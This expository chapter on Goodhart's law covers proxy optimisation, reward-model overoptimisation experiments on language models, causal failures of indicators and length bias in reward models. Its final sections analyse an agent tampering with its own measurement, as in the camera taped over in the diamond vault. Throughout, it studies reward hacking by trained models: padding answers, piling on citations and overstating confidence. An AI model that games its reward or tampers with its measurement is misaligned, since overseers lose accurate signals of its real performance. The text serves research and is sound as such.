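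### Goals with omitted features

The circle in Garrabrant's example works like a budget, since a very high proxy leaves no room for the goal. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020) built a general model around this idea. The state of the world is a list of n features, such as people's happiness or the beauty of their surroundings, each with a minimum value. The goal depends on all n features, while the proxy depends on only some of them. Each feature uses resources, and total resource use must stay within a limit. The goal, the proxy and resource use are continuous and rise with every feature they depend on. The model has no uncertainty, and the optimiser approaches a state in which the proxy is as high as the resource limit allows.

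In such a state, every feature the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the optimiser could lower it, use the freed resources on a feature the proxy includes, and raise the proxy further.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, illustrates the model with two features, happiness x and beauty y. The goal is x + y, the proxy is x, both floors are 0 and the budget is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

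The best state is x = y = 3.32, where the goal equals 6.64. Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), with some of the budget unspent, and the optimiser spends the rest of the budget before it changes beauty.

| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The last step lowers beauty by one unit and raises happiness by only 0.08 units. At the end, the regret is 2.40 and the harm is 1.75.

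Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition under which the loss can become arbitrarily large. The condition, which they call compactness, is that for any level of the goal, the states that the budget allows (ignoring the floors) and that reach at least that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, trading one feature for another without limit must eventually lower the goal. They prove that the condition holds if and only if, for every proxy of this type and every level of the goal, some omitted feature could have a floor so low that optimisation pushes the goal down to that level or below. In the example, lowering the floor of beauty from 0 to −100 raises the maximum happiness only from 4.25 to 4.32, but the goal ends at about −96.

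Neth objects that this theorem depends on where the floors are. If beauty cannot fall below 0 and the world starts at (2, 2), maximising happiness raises the goal, x + y, from 4 to 4.25. The damage would be great if the floor were low, but the theorem gives no reason to think it is. Neth also objects that compactness excludes any goal with a worst possible value. An S-shaped function can squeeze x + y into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the ranking of states. Compactness then fails, but the optimiser still ends up in the same bad state.

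Neth replaces compactness with two conditions, minimal balance for regret and actual balance for harm. Minimal balance holds when every state with the highest possible goal value has some omitted feature above its floor. Maximising the proxy drives all omitted features to their floors, so it misses every such state and causes regret. Actual balance holds when some omitted feature is above its floor in the starting state, and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the starting state. Maximising the proxy then causes harm. In the example, minimal balance holds wherever the world starts, but actual balance holds at (3, 3) and not at (2, 2).

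Actual balance is the assumption that losing some omitted feature entirely would outweigh anything the proxy could gain, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Whether it holds for a given proxy is an empirical question. The argument depends mostly on the theorem about floors, which assumes that every feature uses resources. If healthier pupils learn faster, for instance, neglecting their health does not free resources for exam marks, and looking after it helps an optimiser that targets only marks. The results also concern only the long run and, as Neth points out, do not show how quickly the goal falls or whether it rises first.

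Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the proxy as optimisation proceeds, so that it always includes the features to which the goal is currently most and least sensitive. If the other features stay constant, this leads to the best state. Neth replies that anyone who could measure all those sensitivities would hardly need a proxy, and prefers the more modest rule of stopping when things seem to be getting worse.

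### The reward-model experiments of 2022

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, made the first systematic measurements of this effect in language models. Human ratings were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the goal. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used 90% of these labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, as proxies.

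They then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the model itself to raise the proxy's score. To measure the amount of optimisation they used the KL divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. With d as the square root of this divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the change in the gold score by

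best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α and β depend on the proxy. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. With round numbers chosen for illustration, α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak comes at about n = 150, and the whole gain is gone at about n = 24 million. The second curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at e ≈ 2.7 times that distance.

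The researchers chose the first formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and later found that it also predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

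Gao and colleagues attribute the α term partly to regressional failure and the β term mostly to extremal failure, because optimisation moves the answers away from those on which the proxy was trained. They rule out normally distributed noise as the cause of the decline but acknowledge that noise with another distribution might produce it. Heavy-tailed noise can produce such a decline, so the cause can't be identified from the shape of the curve alone. A fall below the starting level would be better evidence of extremal failure, because selection under independent noise cannot lower the goal's average value.

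The gold model is itself a proxy for human judgement. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the proxy's top-scoring answer was "A sponge", which is correct and has a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, the top-scoring answer was about a tornado and has a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it was a pothole, which has a gold score of 0.55, higher than the correct answer. The experiment measures how far a small model departs from a large one, and it can't detect any error the two share.

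### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Later work has found the same decline with other training methods. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports it for direct alignment algorithms, which learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. The decline sometimes appears before training has gone through the data once. The survey also reports that reward models that reason in writing before scoring do better on validation tests than models that score immediately, but this advantage shrinks and often reverses when developers optimise against the reasoning models. One would expect this of an extremal failure if the validation tests consist of ordinary answers.

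Retraining the reward model on fresh answers helps, with diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues calculated that if k successive reward models each cover an equal share of the distance d, the final gold score is βd log k higher than with a single model. Going from one model to two then helps as much as going from two to four. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same each time, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

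Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. They had the gold model judge up to 300,000 pairs of answers and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. If N is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

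√min(log N, K)

This fits their measurements with an R² of 97 to 99 per cent. Once K exceeds log N, further optimisation gains nothing, and extra data raises the ceiling very slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 35 per cent, and doubling it would take a trillion. Aouad and colleagues derive the law from a model in which an optimiser uses noisy comparisons to pick among independent, normally distributed rewards. This model resembles the company choosing among applicants, so a regressional account seems to be enough up to the ceiling. The law gives the best achievable gain and does not describe the decline that follows when an optimiser goes too far.

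Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, observed such a decline with a newer type of proxy, a language model that judges answers against a written list of criteria. They trained models on medical and scientific questions, and every 20 steps a stronger judge graded the models' answers to separate test questions. For the largest model on medical questions, the score given by the stronger judge peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while the score given by the judge used in training kept rising to 72 per cent.

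The table gives the stronger judge's scores as percentages. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600, and the last column gives the late score when each training step used only a random half of the criteria.

| Questions | Model size | Peak | Late | Late, half the criteria dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Medical | 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 26.2 |
| Medical | 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
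| Science | 8 billion | 67.5 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Science | 4 billion | 63.2 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| Science | 1.7 billion | 50.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

The peak is the best of about 30 noisy readings, so the optimizer's curse probably makes it somewhat too high. This could explain part of the fall on medical questions, but hardly the losses of 16 to 22 points in science. Yang and colleagues note that a constant bias in either judge couldn't make one curve fall while the other rises, but they don't claim to have ruled out a bias that grows as the answers change, which could. Dropping criteria made the decline smaller in most cases but didn't prevent it.

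*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites Khalaf and colleagues (2025) for four possible patterns: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. The survey cites the same work but calls improvement followed by decline inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among finished answers.

*Better Call Reward* (2026), a small study of a model trained on legal questions, reports an almost immediate decline in accuracy. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. After training, the model's answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. On a larger set of 320 questions, it got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong, so accuracy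 fell by 43 percentage points. This is harm in the strict sense, and independent noise cannot explain it. An extremal account does not fit well either, because accuracy was already falling within the first tenth of training.

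## Acting on an indicator that does not cause the goal

Good legal answers often contain citations, but adding citations, as the model trained on legal questions did, does not make an answer correct. A proxy like this can fail even at ordinary values, because someone raises it without affecting the goal. Garrabrant classifies this failure as causal.

Take a barometer. Let X be today's air pressure, M the barometer's reading and G how fine tomorrow's weather is, each expressed as a deviation from its average:

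X := N₁

M := X + N₂

G := X + N₃

The three random terms are independent and normally distributed, N₁ with variance 1 and the other two with variance 0.25. Pressure drives both the reading and the weather, and no arrow connects those two. Their correlation is 1/1.25 = 0.8, and because they have the same variance, 0.8 is also the slope for predicting one from the other:

E[G | M = 2] = 0.8 × 2 = 1.6

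E[G | do(M = 2)] = 0

Someone who waits for a day with a reading of 2 gets fine weather, but if they turn the needle to 2 on a random day, they get average weather, which is 1.6 lower than the reading would normally predict. Turning the needle doesn't make the weather worse, so it does harm only if it has a side effect, like the injured feet of the basketball players in high heels.

### Three places to intervene

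Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish interventions on the metric, on an intermediary between the goal and the metric, and on a cause of both. We can add an intermediary to the barometer model by having the needle respond to the air inside the instrument's case, which normally has the same pressure as the air outside.

| Intervention | Average reading | Average weather | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
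| None | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Set the needle to 2 | 2 | 0 | undefined, as the reading is constant |
| Pump the air in the case to 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Set the air pressure outside to 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Setting the metric changes nothing else in the model. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters grades, which makes them useless as a measure of learning, or less useful if the teacher alters only some of them. Similarly, turning up half of a set of barometers by 2 lowers the correlation between reading and weather across the whole set from 0.8 to 0.6. Turning up every barometer by 2 leaves the correlation at 0.8, as it did when the school drilled every pupil, but the weather predicted from the readings is now 1.6 better than the actual weather.

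Pumping air into the case also raises only the reading. In Manheim and Garrabrant's own diagram, the goal affects an intermediary, which affects the metric (goal → intermediary → metric). For example, a pupil's understanding determines what they write, which determines the mark. A teacher who dictates the answers raises marks without affecting understanding.

Setting the outside pressure to 2 improves the weather by 2, more than the 1.6 that a reading of 2 used to predict. The correlation between the barometer and the weather nevertheless falls to 0, because only the two independent errors still vary. The correlation can therefore collapse without any harm to the goal or any overestimate of it. Later choices based on the barometer will be worse, though, since the expected weather is now 2 at every reading. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains general test-taking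 skills, after which pupils' scores on two tests are less closely correlated than before.

They add that extreme interventions can be less effective than moderate ones. This does not happen in the linear model, where setting the pressure to 3 raises the weather to 3. It would require a side effect or a nonlinear link.

Manheim and Garrabrant also write that causal failure requires no misunderstanding of the relationships, but they later attribute it to mistaken understanding or lack of foresight. The two statements are compatible if the first refers to collapse and the second to overestimates. The action causes collapse regardless of what the person acting knows. Planners who fill a valley with windmills slow the wind there and invalidate their old wind-speed model, even if they foresaw this. An overestimate requires a wrong prediction, and anyone using the correct model would predict that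 turning the needle does not change the weather.

### Mistakes that selection forgives

By Garrabrant's test, a failure is causal if it goes away when one picks a case in which the proxy is already high instead of making the proxy high. The barometer's failure is causal by this test, since days with a reading of 2 have exactly the weather the reading predicts. Manheim and Garrabrant accordingly describe three mistakes about the causal graph that can lead only to regressional or extremal failure, as long as the regulator only selects cases and does not intervene.

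A regulator may overlook a shared cause and believe that the goal and metric are directly linked. Someone who knows nothing of air pressure can still choose good days by the barometer. This fails when the days to choose from hardly differ in pressure. Among days with a pressure of exactly 1, the weather averages 1 at every barometer reading, but someone relying on the usual link would still predict 1.6 from a reading of 2. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a change of regime.

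A regulator who overlooks an intermediary between the goal and the metric also overlooks the noise it adds. If a goal with variance 1 reaches the metric through two links, each with an error of variance 0.25, then the predicted goal for a metric of 2 is 1.33. A regulator who knows about only one of the links predicts 1.6. Only people who calculate the error from a theory of the instrument make this mistake, because a prediction fitted to past readings already includes the noise from both links.

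The metric may also have a cause that the regulator ignores, as when temperature affects a barometer's reading. If the effect of temperature has the same distribution as the error the regulator allowed for, it only adds noise. If the effect has a different distribution, the regulator's model is insufficient in the sense of the previous section, and if the effect is non-linear, Manheim and Garrabrant count it as a change of regime. The failure becomes causal when someone heats the barometer to change its reading.

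### Parents, children, siblings and strangers

Justin Shovelain and Jeremy Gillen sort proxies by their position in the graph. A parent proxy causes the goal, a child proxy is an effect of it, a sibling proxy shares a cause with it, and a disconnected proxy has no causal link to it. The table assumes that each type of proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal in past data and that the variances are the same as in the barometer model.

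| Proxy | Graph | Average goal among cases with M = 2 | Average goal after do(M = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | M → G | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Child | G → M | 1.6 | 0 |
| Sibling | M ← X → G | 1.6 | 0 |
| Disconnected | no path | 0 | 0 |

Money is a parent of happiness. It works as a proxy until more money no longer makes people happier and pursuing it uses up other causes of happiness, such as free time and good relationships. This is an extremal failure, or a case of omitted features in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

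The result of a test for a few common contaminants is a child of water quality. It fails as a proxy when the water contains a contaminant the test doesn't cover. If the people responsible for the water also choose which chemicals to test for, they can get a good result by choosing ones that are unlikely to be present.

An employment test result indicates good work because skill causes both. It stops being a reliable indicator when it gains another cause that people can influence, such as knowing the questions in advance.

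The number of pirates has fallen over the past 200 years while the climate has warmed, but recruiting pirates would not cool it. Correlations like this appear when someone searches through enough variables, or forgets how rarely two arbitrary quantities are causally related. Garrabrant's test gives a different result here than for the barometer, because choosing years with many pirates would not give lower temperatures than creating pirates would. The failure of a disconnected proxy therefore comes from a statistical error rather than from the intervention.

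Whether an action improves the goal depends on its routes through the causal graph as well as on the proxy's position. Training applicants in the skills for the job improves both their test results and their work, even though the test is only a sibling of the goal. If the proxy is a child of the goal, a rise in it is a sign of success when every route from the action to the proxy runs through the goal. If the proxy is a sibling, every route must run through the shared cause.

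A variable's position in the causal diagram can also change over time, since money may make people happier and happier people may earn more. Shovelain and Gillen's full diagram therefore has a separate copy of each variable for each point in time, which removes such loops. The goal an action is meant to affect always lies in the future.

### The dog barometer

In *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning*, a 2021 conference paper, Ashton built a small simulated environment to test whether learning algorithms treat producing a high reading the same as seeing one. A dog in Scotland wants to go for a walk and has to decide when to leave and whether to wear its coat. In each period, pressure is equally likely to be high or low, and the barometer shows it correctly nine times in ten. High pressure is followed by sun in the next period nine times in ten, and low pressure is followed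 by rain equally often. The dog sees the barometer and the current weather but not the pressure.

In each period the dog can wait, press a button that makes the next reading high, or go for a walk with or without the coat. It loses 1 point each time it waits or presses the button. It earns 8 points for walking without the coat in the sun and 4 for walking with it in the rain. It loses 8 points for walking with the coat in the sun or without it in the rain.

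Ashton trained two standard algorithms, DQN and A2C, ten times each with their default settings. DQN estimates the value of every action from a memory of past experience. It is off-policy, meaning that it learns the best behaviour from data gathered while behaving differently. A2C is on-policy and learns only from the results of its current behaviour. DQN trained for 100,000 walks and A2C for 20,000, and Ashton then scored each resulting strategy over 10,000 more. As a baseline, he repeated everything with the pressure visible. In a second experiment, pressure stayed the same from one period to the next with a probability of 0.75.

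| | Mean score, pressure visible | Mean score, pressure hidden | Strategy learned with pressure hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, A2C | 4.80 | 4.15 | waits for a high reading |
| First experiment, DQN | 5.39 | 2.05 | presses the button if the reading is low, then leaves without a coat |
| Second experiment, A2C | 4.58 | 3.58 | dresses by the reading, but waits if it is low and the sun is out |
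| Second experiment, DQN | 4.60 | 0.87 | presses the button in all ten runs, in two of them more often |

With the pressure hidden, DQN learned to press the button in all twenty runs and A2C in none. In the first experiment, the chance of sun after a genuine high reading is 0.82, so leaving without a coat earns 5.12 points on average. After a press, the reading is high whatever the pressure, so the chance of sun is 0.5 and leaving without a coat earns 0 on average. Compared with waiting, pressing has a regret of about 2.1 points. But DQN's dog still does better than one that ignores the barometer, which can earn at most 0 on average.

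Pressing the button is worse when pressure persists, because a low reading then means the next day's pressure will probably be low too. The walk after a press loses 2.56 points on average. A dog that dressed by the reading and never pressed the button would earn 3.48, four times DQN's score.

Ashton suggests two related reasons for the difference. DQN's memory does not record which action preceded a reading, so it mixes genuine high readings with forced ones, and good walks after the genuine readings raise the estimated value of both. Because DQN learns off-policy, it can also credit pressing with results from walks on which the dog never pressed. A2C's result surprised him because it had the same incomplete view of the world. His explanation is that A2C evaluates only its current behaviour, which determines whether the readings are genuine.

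The algorithms also differ in how they evaluate a press, which may matter as much. DQN normally uses the estimated value of the situation the press leads to, which is a high reading. A2C usually adds up the actual rewards over several steps, so a wet walk after a press counts directly against pressing. The experiment varied all these features together, so it cannot separate their effects.

Ashton did not use any existing methods for hidden variables, and he thinks that showing the learner its previous observations and actions might solve the problem. He also leaves open whether A2C's success is an artefact of this environment. But he rejects the charge that he set up a straw man, because hidden variables are almost certain in real applications and their effects may last longer than any history a learner is given. The dog has learned a wrong theory of the weather. It does not tamper with its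 reward, which comes from the walk itself.

### How a reward model comes to value length

Developers of language models face the barometer problem when they train a reward model on human ratings. Gao and colleagues describe a case in which informative answers are both longer and better. The reward model learns to score longer answers higher, so optimising against it produces longer answers that are no better. Gao and colleagues regard causal failure as a generalisation of regressional failure and would expect the two to look alike in their experiments.

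Under Garrabrant's test, whether quality improves depends on how the answers become longer. Best-of-n sampling only selects among generated answers, so if the longer ones are still more informative on average, choosing them also improves quality. Reinforcement learning can lengthen answers through repetition, which increases length without improving quality.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a similar case. A hidden variable, user engagement, increases both the quality of an answer's content and its length. The reward model sees the length exactly but assesses the content with some error. Suppose that engagement plays the part of pressure, with the variances of the barometer model, and that the error in assessing content also has a variance of 0.25. The best linear prediction of quality is then

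0.64 × assessed content + 0.29 × length

Two units of padding raise the predicted quality by 0.57 but do not change the actual quality. The weight on length is still statistically justified, because length helps to predict quality when the assessment of content is imperfect. With a perfect assessment, the weight would be 0. Padding can't raise the score from a reward model that ignores length, but that model predicts the quality of ordinary answers less accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.21 instead of 0.16.

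In the simulation, a causal adjustment brought the weight on length to about 0. This was correct because the simulation was built so that length had no effect on preferences. A developer with real ratings does not know in advance whether length affects preferences, and some questions do need long answers.

Real ratings may have several hidden causes. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point to confounding by factors specific to each user. For instance, experts may ask harder questions, receive longer answers and grade differently from beginners. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in the 2025 workshop paper *On the strength of goodhart's law*, conclude more generally that learning from a causal structure without knowing it separates the proxy from the goal. They distinguish three structures: ordinary confounding, as in the barometer model; a new structure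 they call mirror confounding; and a cascading structure adapted from earlier work. Each contains a goal, a proxy, the covariates from which the model learns and any hidden variables.

### Padding the answer and keeping the content

A direct test of whether a reward model rewards length itself would change the length of an answer and nothing else. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *One Bias After Another*, using school mathematics problems. For each problem, a language model generated an incorrect answer (184 words on average), a correct one (171 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model without a length bias should score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often, whether or not the correct answer is padded.

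None of the five reward models they tested did. The oldest, built on the DeBERTa model, was no better than chance at ordinary lengths but usually picked the correct answer once that answer was padded. Several newer ones made the opposite error, often ranking a concise wrong answer above a padded correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers and apparently overcorrected.

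Skywork-Llama-8B, one of these newer models, shows why the test needs an intervention. Across the varied answers in a standard benchmark, its scores rise with length, with a rank correlation of 0.27. This may be because the longer answers tend to be better. A developer who looked only at the correlation would try to correct a preference for length in a model that already penalises padding. The padding test is imperfect too, because padding also dilutes the information in an answer, and a reward model may be penalising the dilution rather than the length.

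*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also reports that ordinary reward models give lower scores to longer mathematical answers. The answers it compares can differ in content as well as length, so content could explain part of the pattern. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) compares rewrites that differ in length but not content, and finds that length does not affect the scores given by reward models trained with its method.

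Such rewrites are difficult to make because a language model asked to improve an answer may also change its length or style. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) reports this problem in its training data and adds pairs of answers labelled as ties to teach the reward model which differences to ignore.

Length is one of several indicators of this type. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects for five features of style, including length and the proportion of words an answer shares with the question. Fein and colleagues found that starting a correct answer with an expression of doubt lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 per cent. They also found that when the user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a reward model would otherwise have judged correctly, the models favoured the user's answer in 24 to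 63 per cent of cases.

The researchers could reduce the bias for length and expressions of doubt by removing the direction in the reward model's internal activations that corresponds to each feature. This did not work for agreement with the user. Removing that direction reduced agreement with wrong suggestions but also with correct ones, or had other drawbacks.

### When a correction moves the problem

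If the reward favours length, the obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty for it. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter language model with three strengths of length penalty, doing four runs for each. The table compares no penalty with the strongest one.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
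| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well its confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate on open questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only that and answer length would have reported a success. Training without a penalty left confidence and open-question accuracy at their original levels, which shows that the penalty caused the loss of accuracy.

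Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimisation pressure moving from length to expressed confidence. Expressing doubt takes extra words, so a length penalty discourages it, and reward models already tend to score confident answers higher. The experiment does not separate the accuracy lost to this shift from the accuracy lost to the shortening itself.

They also re-examined a published correction, applied after training, that removes the relation between reward and answer length. Across all prompts, it cut the average strength of the correlation from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n sampling compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the four strongest reward models had a negative correlation after the correction. In three of them, this correlation was stronger than the one before the correction. On mathematics problems, the accuracy of the selected answers fell by 3.6 percentage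 points for one reward model. The prompt is a shared cause of an answer's length and its reward, so a correction estimated across prompts need not hold within them.

A better benchmark of fixed answers would not necessarily reveal such failures. Lamparth and colleagues prove this with four cases that share the same test answers, reward model, correction and true quality of every answer, but start the optimisation from different models. In the first case, the correction removes the bias cleanly. In the second, it improves quality but introduces another bias. In the third, it lowers quality by replacing one bias with another, and in the fourth, it lowers quality by overcorrecting. Any score computed from the test answers is the same in all four cases, just as the two towns with different causal models had the same table of kitchens and certificates.

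Developers can tell the cases apart by optimising against the corrected reward model and checking the new answers for quality and for other biases. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward models, and none reported enough of these measurements to show that it had removed a bias rather than just moved it. Five showed a loss of true quality in at least one setting, but in two of them the loss appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the methods.

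## An agent that alters its own measurement

Ashton's dog could force the barometer but could not alter its own reward. But developers often reward an agent by a measurement that the agent can alter. An agent that raises its reward by changing the link between goal and proxy is tampering. *A Model of Goodhart's Law* lists tampering separately from extremal failure because tampering can happen at ordinary values of the proxy.

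The usual example is a diamond in a vault. Fronsdal takes it from a problem that the AI researcher Paul Christiano posed in 2021. A camera points at the vault, and the owner rewards the agent every morning that the picture shows a diamond. Suppose a thief comes on half of all nights, and the owner replaces a stolen diamond the next day. The agent has time either to guard the vault, which stops nine thieves in ten, or to tape a photograph of the diamond over the lens, but not both.

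G := 0 if a thief comes and nobody stops him, otherwise 1

C := 1 if the agent covers the lens, otherwise 0

M := 1 if C = 1, otherwise G

Two paths lead from the agent to the picture:

```
agent → guarding → diamond (G) → picture (M)
agent → lens (C) → picture (M)
```

On the first path, the agent can improve the picture only by keeping the diamond safe. The second path bypasses the diamond.

| What the agent does | Diamond still there | Picture shows a diamond |
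|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Guards the vault | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Covers the lens | 0.50 | 1.00 |

An agent that maximises the proxy covers the lens. The owner then expects a diamond every morning but has one on only half of them, so the overestimate is 0.5 and the regret is 0.45. The agent does no harm compared with leaving the vault unguarded, but if it used to guard the diamond before it discovered the tape, the harm is 0.45.

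Until then the picture had always been accurate. The proxy had no noise, and a picture of a diamond is not an unusual value. The owner could not have foreseen the failure from her records, because the lens had been clear on every night they covered.

Fronsdal describes tampering as a change in the causal structure of the environment. Whether the structure changes depends on which variables the modeller includes. With C in the model, all three lines stay the same, and the arrow from the diamond to the picture has no effect while the lens is covered. An owner who left C out would have written M := G, and the agent would seem to her to have replaced that line with M := 1. The larger model is more useful because she can find the second path in it before the agent does.

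### Fronsdal's path condition

Fronsdal proposes a formal condition for what he calls a potential tampering mechanism. A path must lead from the agent's parameters θ to some node v for which

efficiency(v, M) × efficiency(v, G) ≤ 0

Here efficiency(v, M) is the cosine of the angle between the gradients of v and the proxy. Informally, raising v raises either the proxy or the goal, but not both.

To calculate this for the vault, suppose that the agent can now do both things on the same night, and that its two parameters are the probability g of guarding and the probability c of covering the lens. The averages are

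G = 0.5 + 0.45g

M = c + (1 − c)(0.5 + 0.45g)

At g = c = 0, the gradient of the goal is (0.45, 0), that of the proxy is (0.45, 0.5) and that of the lens is (0, 1). The lens has an efficiency of 0.74 for the proxy and 0 for the goal, so the product is 0 and the condition holds. Guarding has an efficiency of 0.67 for the proxy and 1 for the goal, so the condition does not hold for guarding.

Fronsdal describes three simple structures that meet the condition. In the first, the proxy has a cause that does not affect the goal. His example is an agent that should collect diamonds but gets the same reward for rocks. If it can find one diamond or five rocks an hour, it earns a reward of 8 for an eight-hour day of collecting diamonds, and 40 for a day of collecting rocks, which brings in no diamonds. In this structure, the proxy must not be a cause of the goal, or the rocks would affect the goal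 through the proxy.

The second structure is a shared cause with opposite effects. An agent divides a fixed budget among N people, and the proxy is the average amount per person. The goal is the same average minus a penalty of 1,000,000 for every person by which N departs from the required population. With a budget of 100 and a required population of 100:

| Population | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|
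| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 99 | 1.01 | about −1 million |
| 1 | 100 | about −99 million |

An agent that controls N removes everybody but one person. As an exercise, Fronsdal leaves a variant in which the proxy is the total instead of the average and everyone counts for at least 0.01. In this variant, the agent instead gives the whole budget to one person and then adds as many people as it can, since each one adds 0.01 to the total without using any of the budget. If the goal keeps its penalty, each added person also lowers the goal by a million.

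In the third structure, an intermediary lies on a path between the goal and the proxy, and the path can run in either direction. Fronsdal's example is the camera, which has the same causal structure as pumping air into the barometer's case, except that the agent being optimised makes the change.

### Where the condition is too broad

The condition shows where the goal might suffer, but it can hold even while the goal improves. If the vault agent is trained from g = c = 0 by small steps along the proxy's gradient, the probability of covering the lens reaches 1 when the probability of guarding is 0.63. Training then stops because the picture can't get any better. The diamond is now safe on 78 per cent of nights, up from 50, so training has done no harm. There is still regret, because 95 per cent was possible, and the proxy overestimates the diamond's safety by 0.22.

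In the population example, the loss comes from the size of the penalty. If each missing person costs 0.5 instead of a million, the condition still holds just below a population of 100, and the goal at first falls as the agent removes people. It reaches about −36 at a population of 14. Below that, the rising average outweighs the penalty, and at a population of 1 the goal stands at 50.5, far above its starting value of 1. The signs of two gradients at one point don't determine where a long optimisation ends. (At exactly 100 the goal has a kink, so its gradient there is undefined.)

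The condition also holds for some harmless nodes, because it allows the product of the efficiencies to be 0. If the agent plays a radio while it works, the volume affects neither the diamond nor the picture, so both efficiencies are 0 and the condition holds for the radio. It also holds for anything the agent can't affect. The number of thieves has a gradient of zero in θ, so its efficiencies are 0/0, which counts as 0. His requirement of a path from θ excludes the thieves, although it doesn't exclude a camera in a locked case that the agent can touch but not move. A strict inequality would exclude all these harmless nodes, but it would also exclude the lens and the rocks.

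The formal and informal versions also give different results for the picture itself. By the formula, the picture's efficiency is 1 for the proxy, since it is the proxy, and 0.67 for the goal at the start of training, so the condition does not hold. Under the informal version it holds, because forcing the picture to show a diamond does not affect the diamond. But then the condition holds for every proxy that does not cause its goal, including an ordinary barometer, so it no longer separates tampering from the failures of non-causal indicators. The rocks raise a similar doubt, because an agent that collects them leaves the reward mechanism unchanged and only gives it an input that it cannot distinguish from a diamond.

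Fronsdal lists the question of when a causal model contains tampering as open, which seems right. The condition doesn't consider whether changing a node would help the agent get what it is optimising for.

### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram adds this information to a causal graph. It has a decision node for the agent's choice, a utility node for what the agent maximises, and ordinary nodes for everything else. Arrows into the decision node show what the agent knows when it chooses. In the vault example, utility is the reward, which depends on the picture.

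The AI researcher Tom Everitt and his colleagues developed a series of tests on such diagrams. The earliest appears in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), which defines an agent as having an intervention incentive on a variable X if it could obtain more utility by also being able to choose the value of X. A diagram is compatible with such an incentive if and only if a directed path leads from X to utility after the arrows that bring the agent useless information are removed.

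By this test, the vault agent has an incentive to intervene on thieves. It would gain if it could keep them away, but it has no way to do so. A later paper, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), describes this as a shortcoming of the first definition, which overstates an agent's incentives by including events the agent can't bring about.

The revised concept is the instrumental control incentive, which *Agent Incentives* (2021) sets out in full. Take the agent's best decision, and change X alone to the value it would have had under some other decision. If the expected utility changes, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X. The graphical criterion is a directed path from the decision to utility that passes through X:

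decision → … → X → … → utility

The table compares the three tests on the vault, with Fronsdal's condition calculated by the formula at the start of training.

| Variable | Fronsdal's condition | Intervention incentive possible | Instrumental control incentive possible |
|---|---|---|---|
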